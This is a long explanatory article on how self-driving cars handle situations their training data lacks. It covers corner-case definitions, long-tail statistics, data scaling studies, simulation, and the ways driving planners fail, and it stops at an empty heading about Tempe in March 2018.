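# Self-driving cars in situations outside their training, and the use and misuse of general knowledge in driving

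## What counts as a situation outside a self-driving car's training?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer drives, with nobody at the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines an *automated driving system* as the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis, whether on all roads or only on some. Such systems already work in ordinary traffic. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reported a total of more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for these systems, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

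SAE International's scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 system does all the driving and brings the car to a safe state by itself when it cannot continue, but only under conditions its maker has specified. A Level 5 system does the same anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage.

### From sensors to steering

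The classic design splits driving into stages. Suppose a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van. Cameras record the street, while radar and lidar (a sensor that bounces laser light off things) measure how far away everything is. A recognition stage turns these signals into a list of objects, here a stationary van and a cyclist moving at a certain speed. A prediction stage then estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, and forecasts that the cyclist will most likely swing out to pass the van. Finally, a planning stage picks a path and speed that leave the cyclist room to do so, and the car steers and brakes accordingly.

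The design is appealing largely because engineers can inspect each stage separately. Its weakness is that errors in one stage carry over into later ones, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. If the recognition stage misses the cyclist, the planner won't make room for them. The hand-designed lists also leave things out, such as whether a vehicle is on fire. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a typical entry for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on.

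An *end-to-end model* replaces the stages with one trained network that takes in sensor data and puts out a driving path, with no hand-written steps between. It learns mostly by imitating recorded driving or by trial and error. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted by Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" strictly describes a way of training, in which corrections flow back through the entire network, and that a network of several distinct modules can also be trained this way. Waymo's own system is trained this way but keeps separate modules, and a further layer of software checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

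Both designs are *narrow* systems, meaning developers build and train them for one task. The opposite is general-purpose AI, which CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes as models that perform many kinds of task. Although the driving task is narrow, its setting is not. A chess program is also narrow, but only chess pieces ever appear on its board. A driving system has to respond to whatever is on the street, which could include a house fire, a funeral or a loose horse.

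### Inside and outside the training data

A driving system learns from recordings and simulations of traffic. Some situations occur in this data thousands of times, some once, and many never. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the data represents and how often each occurs. A situation is *out-of-distribution* if the data represents it barely or not at all.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, put this in mathematical form. Let $x$ be what the sensors record and $y$ the correct description of it, for instance which parts of an image show road and which show a pedestrian. Let $P$ be the distribution of such pairs in the training data. A new observation is then a corner case exactly when

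$$P(x, y) \approx 0.$$

This formula depends on one particular data set, not on how odd the scene looks to a person, so fog stops being a corner case once the developer trains on enough foggy recordings. Schmidt and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when a definition ignores the training data. An earlier catalogue of corner cases lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, while BMW and Daimler have automated systems that drive only in traffic jams. The formula also depends on the sensors, because $x$ is the recording and not the street itself. A pitch-dark road may be far outside what a camera-based model has learned but ordinary for one that uses lidar.

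The industry usually calls such a situation an *edge case*, though it tends to use the term more loosely. Tech Brew describes edge cases as unexpected and rare by definition, and so excludes the trouble Waymo's cars have had with school buses, which are relatively common. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues for defining an edge case as anything that the training data lacks or under-represents, whether or not people find it unusual. Ice cream trucks in winter can qualify, as can road workers' bright vests if the cars that collected the data avoided roadworks. By this definition a school bus may well be an edge case even though school buses are common, but that would not excuse handling it badly.

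Koopman also holds that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect is, by definition, an encounter with an edge case. That seems too strong, because it makes missing data the cause of every error by definition, so no error could count against the idea. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish risky situations that the training data does contain, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. These stay dangerous because the view is blocked and time is short. The definition in terms of missing data works without Koopman's extra claim.

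To show what "outside" means, Koopman draws the training data as dots on a flat sheet. The dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days, and people usually presume that the system will handle any new dot that lands inside a cluster. A new dot between the clusters, point A, might be a damp road after the rain has stopped, with no puddles but not yet dry. The system has no data for damp roads, so it may arbitrarily treat this one as entirely dry or entirely wet. Point B is far from both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, where the data provides no basis for any response.

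The drawing has two dimensions, while real driving data has very many, and Koopman offers it only as an aid to intuition. It still shows that an unfamiliar situation need not look extreme, since point A is an everyday road. Koopman adds a harder example, a dry road made slippery by spilled oil or sand. If the dots recorded only what the cameras show, that road could land in the middle of the dry cluster, and its distance from the training data would not reveal the danger.

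Oily dry roads belong to the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together are common enough to matter. The training data probably lacks any given one of them.

The *operational design domain* is a different boundary from the training distribution. It is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designs a system and within which it may drive. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to describe this domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. The training distribution depends instead on the data the system learned from, so a car can be inside its domain and still meet something its training did not cover. For example, a domain of "city streets in fair weather" excludes snow but not a fallen tree, a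 street parade or a man with a disco ball. In one of SAE International's own examples, a Level 4 car comes upon unannounced roadworks inside its domain and cannot get past, so it contacts a person elsewhere, who sends it a new path. This is *remote assistance*, in which human staff answer a driverless car's questions or guide it from a distance.

### New objects, new conditions, new combinations

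In an interview with Tech Brew, Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-driving company May Mobility, explained what a new object is with the example of someone carrying a disco ball down the street. The street, the light and the person are familiar, but the disco ball is not. Schmidt and colleagues call this a semantic corner case, in which the image as a whole is fairly probable under the training data, but one region and its correct label have almost no probability. Olson thinks general-purpose vision software handles such objects fairly well. That is plausible, since a car can often steer around an object it can't name, as long as it measures the object's size and position correctly.

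A new condition, such as snow, fog or a low sun, alters the entire image while the objects in it remain ordinary cars and pedestrians. Most examples in the literature are visual in this way, but *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) also lists a car that comes out of the Channel Tunnel into a country where everyone drives on the left. The objects there may all be easy to recognise, but their positions on the road mean something different.

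A situation can be outside a car's training because it combines familiar things in a new way. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such scenes semantic anomalies in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, and they start with two incidents involving Tesla cars. In one, a truck was carrying traffic lights that were not in use, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. In the other, a car braked for a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard. The recognition software arguably identified the objects correctly both times. Elhafsi and colleagues argue that even a detector that measured its own uncertainty perfectly could report the sign on the billboard without flagging anything unusual. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) adds an example in which a car mistook a full moon for a traffic light.

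Whether a new combination counts as out-of-distribution therefore depends on what one measures. Trucks and traffic lights are both common in the data, but traffic lights on a truck are almost absent. Schmidt and colleagues accept that, for a recognition model that ignores location, a known object in an unusual place is not a corner case. That may be right for the recognition model, but the car still brakes for the billboard.

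A car can also make the dangerous error of driving on when it should stop. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares the billboard with a fire hose. A car doesn't need to respond to a hose coiled on a fire engine, but when the hose lies full of water across a lane at a fire, the car must stop and wait until someone waves it through. A system that classifies the hose as flat debris will drive over it.

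The clearest example of a situation outside a self-driving car's training involves a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any reasonable training set contains. Koopman compares two scenes. In one, a person is resting a hand on a stop sign's permanent roadside pole. The car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross (if they mean to), and then drive on. In the other, a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side marked "slow".

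Both scenes could produce the same list of detected objects: a person, a pole and a stop sign, close together. The right behaviour differs because the first person is part of the traffic and the road worker is directing it. A system that mistakes the worker for a pedestrian will pause and then drive into a lane that may be full of oncoming cars. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will wait at an ordinary junction for a signal that never comes.

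A permanent stop sign differs from a road worker's in that its pole is fixed in the ground, which may be a small detail in a camera image. Other clues help, but each can fail. The worker should be wearing a bright vest but may not be. The roadworks may be out of sight round a corner. A detailed map would show a permanent sign, but maps contain errors, and some cars don't have one. Koopman finds the same difficulty around schools, where drivers must stop for a stop paddle in a crossing guard's outstretched hand but not for one hanging at the guard's side. More pictures of stop signs would not obviously help in these cases, because the system already recognises the sign.

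### Knowledge from outside driving

People handle such scenes using what they know about roadworks, schools and fires, very little of which they learned by driving. Developers are now trying to give cars some of this knowledge.

The usual tool is a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large collections of images and text to answer questions about an image. In an everyday example from Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, the model is asked whether one can park at a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m., and it answers yes, for up to an hour.

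A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model trained further to output driving or robot actions. Hu and colleagues write it as $a = H(F(x))$. The input $x$ includes the camera images, the car's speed and steering, and perhaps an instruction in words. $F$ is the vision-language model, which condenses the input into an internal representation, and $H$ is a smaller component that turns the representation into an action $a$, often a series of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. In some designs one model does everything, while in others it reasons slowly and passes guidance to a faster planner.

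*World knowledge* is what a model has learned about objects, people, language and customs from data that is not about driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a case where it helps, a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside the vehicle may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space would keep going. Waymo's cars run a vision-language model alongside their faster sensor software, and this model can signal the car to turn round or take another route.

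*Grounding* is the degree to which an output depends on what the sensors show in this scene. A model could give the parking answer without using the sign in the picture, because one-hour limits are common. The answer would be correct on many streets but still poorly grounded, and the failure would be noticeable only on a street with a different rule.

*Over-generalisation* means applying a pattern that holds in some situations to one where it does not. A system can do this without any world knowledge. Koopman's team found that an early recognition system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or roadworks. Koopman describes the pattern behind such a failure as a rule that anything yellow must be a road sign. A vision-language model has learned from far more varied material and is unlikely to make that particular mistake,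 but it has also learned far more patterns that it could misapply.

General knowledge can go wrong in a car by being irrelevant to what the car should do, even if it is true. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o had to pick out features of a scene that could confuse an automated car. The model labeled a stop sign on a billboard as normal, and its output described the sign as an important safety reminder for drivers. That is a reasonable remark about billboards, but it leaves out the risk that a car will brake for the picture.

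A car can also misapply relevant knowledge. The rule "stop at a stop sign" is clearly relevant to driving, but a car that obeys it in front of the billboard misapplies it. Developers could try to exclude irrelevant knowledge by subject, for instance by training the model to comment only on what affects the car's path. They cannot exclude the stop sign rule this way, because the car needs it at real stop signs.

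## Why can more driving data not cover every situation?

Rare events make it hard to cover every situation by adding training data. When a car fails because its training data lacks a situation, developers can collect examples of it and train again. Koopman recalls that in the early days, developers expected enough data to eventually capture every edge case. The worked examples that follow show the arithmetic, using illustrative round figures rather than measurements from a real fleet.

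### How often does something new turn up?

A developer can estimate how much its logs are missing without knowing what is missing. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also carries Alan Turing's name. Suppose a log contains $n$ unusual events, sorted into kinds, and $N_1$ of those kinds occur exactly once. The probability that the next event is of a kind not yet in the log is then about

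$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If we remove one event at random from a log of $n$ events, its kind will be missing from the rest of the log only if that kind occurred once. The chance of this is $N_1/n$, where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The next event is in roughly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about $N_1/n$.

Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000,000 unusual events, including 4,000 kinds that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then 4,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.4%. If the fleet meets 500 unusual events a day, about two of them will be of a kind it has never met. The estimate is fairly precise because the log is so long. The worst-case bound in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a typical error of less than 0.08 percentage points.

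That precision depends on events arriving independently from a distribution that never changes, but traffic events don't arrive that way. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that unusual events often affect a whole fleet at once, as when pedestrians wear Halloween costumes or a blizzard covers a city. A fleet might meet almost nothing new for weeks and then dozens of new kinds of event in one evening. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer classifies events. With categories as broad as "object in the road", few kinds will occur only once, while with a very fine classification, thousands will. A sensible rule is to count two situations as different kinds when the car needs to respond to them differently.

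One example of a kind of situation may also not be enough to learn it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea with a threshold $\tau$, so that a situation counts as covered only if the data contains enough examples of it. For any threshold above one, the uncovered share in the illustration would be at least 0.4% and probably much more.

Most of the new kinds of situation, which appear at a rate of two a day, will be harmless, but how often a situation occurs is a poor measure of how much it matters. Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million purchased tickets. The big prizes are the most important fact about the lottery, but the sample will probably not include a million-dollar one. Severe crashes are also rare enough that a large sample of driving may contain none.

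### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Even if a developer had covered every dangerous situation, showing this by driving would take an enormous distance. Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each mile, independently of all other miles. The probability of driving $n$ miles without it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which drops to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ miles without the event, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

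If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, starts from the same round figure and recommends testing for three to ten times the interval between mishaps. That leads to about a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

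The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's total of more than 200 million driverless miles is now in the lower part of that range. But the calculation assumes that the car doesn't change. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Koopman, Kane and Black argue that test driving alone can rule this out only if the count of miles restarts at zero after every fix. Retraining the model on each new edge case therefore improves the car but loses part of the statistical evidence that it is safe.

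The rule of three also applies to single situations. If a situation has never appeared in 300 million miles of logs, it could still occur as often as once every 100 million miles.

### Why does learning slow down in the tail?

A model may also learn very little from the rarest situations in a driving log. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, derive this for a simple network. They write for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems and sells an alternative to learning everything from recorded driving, so their assumptions deserve close scrutiny.

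Rare situations are assumed to follow a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting its weights slightly after each example.

Over $T$ examples, a rare kind comes up about $p_i T$ times, and each time it pushes the weights in the right direction. Almost all the other examples are routine, and routine driving often allows several good choices, such as passing a parked van now or waiting. The recording contains only one of them. A model that already knows both choices are fine therefore keeps getting pushed one way and then the other. These pushes average to zero, but they add up like a random walk, to a size of about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise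 is

$$\frac{p_i T}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p_i\sqrt{Td}.$$

For the model to learn the rare kind, this ratio has to reach some constant, so the number of examples $T$ must be at least on the order of $1/(d\,p_i^2)$. A kind that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples.

Now let $\epsilon$ be the total probability of all kinds from rank $i$ onward, those the model has not yet learned. Under the Zipf distribution, $\epsilon$ is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$, so $p_i$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Putting this into the condition on $T$ gives

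$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,\epsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}, \qquad\text{so at best}\qquad \epsilon \propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 1.25$ the exponent is 0.1, so halving $\epsilon$ takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that cutting an error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand at this rate takes $10^{20}$ times as much data.

This slow decline is in the share of situations the model hasn't learned, not in the crash rate or the average error in the car's path. The tail of rare situations causes only part of the slowness. Under the same distribution, the share of situations missing from the data altogether falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, with an exponent twice as large as that for the unlearned share. Noise from routine driving causes the rest of the slowness.

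| Tail exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the share never met | Data needed to halve the share not learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | about 1,000 times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose the value 1.25 because it reproduces the slow improvement they report for large language models; they did not derive it from traffic. The network in their proof has a single hidden layer, and 90% of its examples are one common type with two equally correct answers. They conjecture, but don't prove, that deeper networks do worse.

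The calculation's most important assumption is that each rare example has its own correct answer, which can be entirely arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help with any other. This is less true of real driving, where a car that has learned to steer round a mattress can probably steer round a sofa. The calculation better fits exceptions to a familiar rule, such as the stop sign in a road worker's hand.

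### Is the difficulty rareness or the shape of the tail?

In Mobileye's formula, everything depends on $\beta$, the shape of the tail. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the shape is not essential. They attribute the problem to the rarity of dangerous situations in an environment with a vast number of variables, including the weather, the road and the behaviour of everyone nearby. As a result, nearly all the data contains almost no information about the events that matter. If a road had only one kind of hazard, which appeared in one scene in a million, there would be no long tail, but the model would still have to learn about the hazard from one scene in a million.

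More driving data cannot cover every situation, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. With 100 ordinary features, such as wet asphalt, a school bus or a hand-held sign, there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 groups of three and almost four million groups of four. Most combinations make no special difference to the driver, but nobody can list in advance the ones that do.

Liu and Feng also prove a theorem about training, in which a computer estimates how to adjust the network by averaging over a batch of examples. They compare this ordinary average with one that keeps only the contributions from safety-critical examples. Under two conditions, both averages estimate the same value, but the variance of the ordinary one is at least $1/p$ times as large, where $p$ is the probability that an example is safety-critical. For one-in-a-million events, the factor is a million. Liu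 and Feng describe this growth as exponential, which is true in terms of $r = -\log_{10} p$, since $1/p = 10^r$.

The conditions are that routine examples contribute nothing to the average adjustment, and that adjustments from critical examples are typically the same size as the rest. Both seem hard to meet at once for a car learning to drive, because routine scenes stop contributing only once the model has mastered them, while Liu and Feng expect the sizes to match mainly at the start of training. They treat both conditions as simplifications that don't have to hold exactly in practice. Mobileye's argument supports this view, since ambiguous choices keep the routine adjustments noisy even in a well-trained model.

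The value of more testing depends on how rare each kind of surprise is, which is the point of Koopman's "heavy tail ceiling". He considers a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testing will turn up each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testing will turn up about 1% of them, and fixing all of those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

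Surprises are equally rare in both cases, so by Liu and Feng's theorem, learning from the raw stream of data is equally hard. The cases differ in whether the developer can make progress by finding and fixing problems. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than anyone can pay.

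A developer can tell roughly which of Koopman's two cases it faces by using the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of surprises whose kind has occurred exactly once as the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. Both cases produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. With 100 kinds, almost none will have occurred exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 will have occurred exactly once, so the estimate is 99%.

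### What have larger data sets achieved?

More data does improve driving models, and several companies have measured by how much, using two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares a model's proposed path with a human driver's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, where its actions change what happens next.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained driving models on up to 30,000 hours of driving at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The models' open-loop error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.188. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

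Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) did a similar study at NVIDIA, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, with 16 to 8,192 hours of driving data. They extrapolated that improving the predicted end position by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. These forecasts are probably optimistic, because earlier ones from the same method had underestimated the data needed. But a larger network matched the smaller one's best result with 63% less data, so part of the apparent limit came from the model.

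The closed-loop results disagree. In the NVIDIA study, the simulated car stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and still left the road about once per kilometre, on two highway routes with hardly any traffic. Zheng and colleagues found no power law in closed loop either. But in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a series of Waymo models on 447,000 hours of human driving, and failures in simulation fell steadily as model size, data and computing power increased together. They counted a failure when the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. They suggest they saw this improvement because they kept the same simple design and changed only the scale.

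The Waymo study is the strongest evidence for scaling, and a reason to be cautious about claiming that scaling has a limit. But its curves bend, and they fit better with an added constant, which represents error that more computing would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues can't yet tell whether this error comes from the unpredictability of traffic or from limits of their set-up, such as the size of the data set.

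All these studies mostly measure ordinary driving. About 92% of the NVIDIA data is lane keeping. The Waymo models receive only a processed description of road users, road lines and traffic lights, not camera images, so the study can't show how they would handle an object that this description leaves out.

### Choosing the data instead of piling it up

Small amounts of the right data can improve how a model handles rare situations. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of manoeuvre that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples of them, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Performance on these manoeuvres improved by 9.7% to 16.9%. With four times the original number of examples, it improved by 22.8% to 32.9%. This took only hundreds or thousands of extra recordings.

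Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automate the choice. Their method divides the available recordings into groups, for instance by city, and estimates from small trial runs how much a model gains from $n$ further clips of group $i$:

$$\Delta U_i(n) \approx a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right).$$

Here $a_i$ is the most the group can contribute and $\tau_i$ determines how quickly the gain runs out. The method keeps adding clips from whichever group currently has the largest expected gain. It matched the performance of training on the full dataset while using 42% fewer clips. But it can only choose among recordings that already exist.

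In response to Mobileye's own theorem, *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes separating the task of finding failures from the task of fixing them. Ordinary training minimises the average error. If the software always fails in a very rare situation, such as when a fallen motorcyclist is lying in the road, that failure hardly changes the average. The proposed method instead minimises the error on the worst scenario, averaged over many variations of that scenario. An AI agent called Meteor looks for such scenarios. In one example, it tests the hypothesis that the car's software overlooks people whose legs or heads are hidden. It searches millions of hours of recordings for feet behind car bonnets and people in draped clothing, and checks whether the software fails on those too. If it does, the examples are added to the training data.

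This removes much of the noise that, according to the theorem, slows learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools, but they give no figures for how much Meteor has improved a car. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Meteor by design leaves out "black swans", the essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. In Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds of surprise, black swans could be a large part of the risk. How much of the tail one can list therefore depends on how many surprises are variations of a named situation.

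### Simulating what the fleet has never met

Developers can generate scenes that their recordings lack. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that produces what a car's cameras and lidar would record. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can draw on far more than the fleet has recorded. Engineers can type a request for a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture or an elephant in the road. They can also replay a real drive, change the car's decision and see what would have followed.

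Waymo's announcement shows simulated scenes but doesn't report how much they improve the driving. *SimScale* (2025) measures the improvement from another kind of simulation. The researchers shifted the car's path in existing recordings and generated the views it would then have had. Training with this simulated data raised scores on a benchmark of difficult driving by up to 8.6 points, and the models kept improving as the researchers added more of it without adding real data. These gains weaken the argument that cars can't learn to handle rare situations because real examples are scarce, although shifting the car's path adds no new kinds of object to the scene.

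The simulators depend on examples too. The simulator in *M4World* (2026) needed extra training on a few real clips of a rare object before it could draw that object reliably. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes a set of simulated rare scenes that uses nine maps, ten categories of vehicle and eight pedestrian figures, a fairly short list of things that can be arranged in many ways. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that systems for generating dangerous scenes can produce physically implausible ones, so a better score on them may not mean less risk on the road. A common precaution, used in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), is to mix simulated scenarios with the few real ones.

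Simulation still leaves a gap because, as Koopman wrote in a 2018 slide deck, it "only tests things you have thought of". Simulation-based risk estimates have the same limit. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, sped up the search for accidents 2 to 20 times compared with plain random sampling, but they sampled from a model of standard traffic behaviour. However fast the search is, it will never produce an event to which that model assigns zero probability.

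Scenarios don't have to come from engineers, since an agent such as Meteor can propose them. But Meteor starts from failures in recordings, and a generator starts from its own training data. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unfamiliar combinations but probably not with enough of them.

One driver describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with room to drive between them. Something looked odd, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a thin cable leash that he couldn't see. A simulator could easily produce a person, a dog and a gap between them, but unless someone had thought to include the leash, the car would learn from that scene to drive through the gap.

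## By what mechanisms does a trained driving system fail in unfamiliar situations?

A trained network produces an output for every input, however little the input resembles its training data. It processes an image of a flooded street with the same arithmetic as an image of a dry one, and outputs a driving path. Recent tests show that driving gets worse in such cases. Much of the decline has one of five causes: the network forces a new object into a familiar category, relies on a cue that only worked in training, treats an effect as a cause, drifts away from the situations in its training data, or assigns its output more confidence than is justified.

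### How much do planners lose when the scene changes?

The clearest measurements come from pairs of test drives that differ in only one respect. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents 100 such pairs, built in CARLA, the standard simulator for academic research on closed-loop driving. One drive contains a familiar kind of scene, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes one thing about it, for instance by replacing the pedestrian with an animal. Both drives use the same stretch of road and the same traffic, so the difference in results measures the effect of the change.

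They tested seven models, five of which contain no language model:

| Planner | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |

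PlanT 2.0 gets object positions directly from the simulator, so it can't misjudge where an object is. Yet its performance dropped more than any other planner's on the changed routes, and it fell behind TransFuser++. Better sensors alone would therefore not close the gap. A hand-written program with the same information succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. This shows that the routes are solvable, but it doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program to cover these scenarios.

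The size of the loss depends on what the car has to do in response to the change. For the four strongest models (one of which, SimLingo, uses a language model), a combined score for driving quality and success fell by 7.2% on average when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual. It fell by 33.6% when they had to steer round something unusual, and by 53.6% when they had to do something rare in the training data, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road.

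A driving system can fail in a new city because the roads are different. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a planner to imitate drivers in Boston and then tested it in simulated traffic in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42% of the nine-second scenarios. They then trained copies of the planner by having them drive among one another on the Singapore map, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding, leaving the road or departing from what the planner had learned in Boston. Success rose to over 90%, although the planner never trained on recordings of Singapore drivers.

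This suggests that most of the original loss came from differences in road layout and in which side of the road cars drive on, with less from local driving manners. But success here means only getting close to the goal in time, so the 90% figure does not measure safety. The planner also worked from processed data on roads and vehicles instead of camera images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, also got worse when it moved from Boston to Singapore. In an open-loop test, its average path error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts.

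Darkness seems to reduce a driving system's accuracy more than rain does. In the closed-loop tests of *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), going from day to night cut accuracy by 31% on average, as did going from the countryside to the city. Replacing cars with animals cut it by 10%, and light rain by 7%. Developers can't predict the effect of a combination by testing each change separately, because the losses don't simply add up. Going from spring days to summer nights cut accuracy by 81%, while a combination of city streets, rain and animals cut it by only 22%, less than the average loss for city streets alone.

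Storms at night are harder. In *Safe2Drive* (2026), the planner LEAD, which has lidar and radar as well as cameras, hit fixed parts of the scene on 7 of 33 stormy-night drives. SimLingo, which has only a camera, did so on 16 of 33. LEAD's extra sensors are a plausible reason for the difference, though the two models differ in other ways too. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), the older planners UniAD and VAD also did notably worse in closed loop when the surrounding cars behaved adversarially.

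### Forced classification

Many recognition systems have a fixed list of categories. Suppose the list is vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If a classifier's only categories are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, the probabilities it assigns to them always add up to one. It must therefore divide all the probability for a loose horse among those three categories.

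A wrong category does not always lead to a wrong action, because the harm depends on how the rest of the system uses the category. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, HiP-AD was more likely to detect animals with clearly visible, humanlike legs as pedestrians. Deer and zebras were therefore more likely to trigger the right response, since a car should stop for them as it would for a person. The models often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ also often predicted the usual angle for a car parked at an odd one, but TransFuser++ sometimes avoided the car anyway.

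The system in the first fatal accident involving a self-driving test car and a pedestrian already had an obvious remedy, a category called "other".

### Tempe, March 2018

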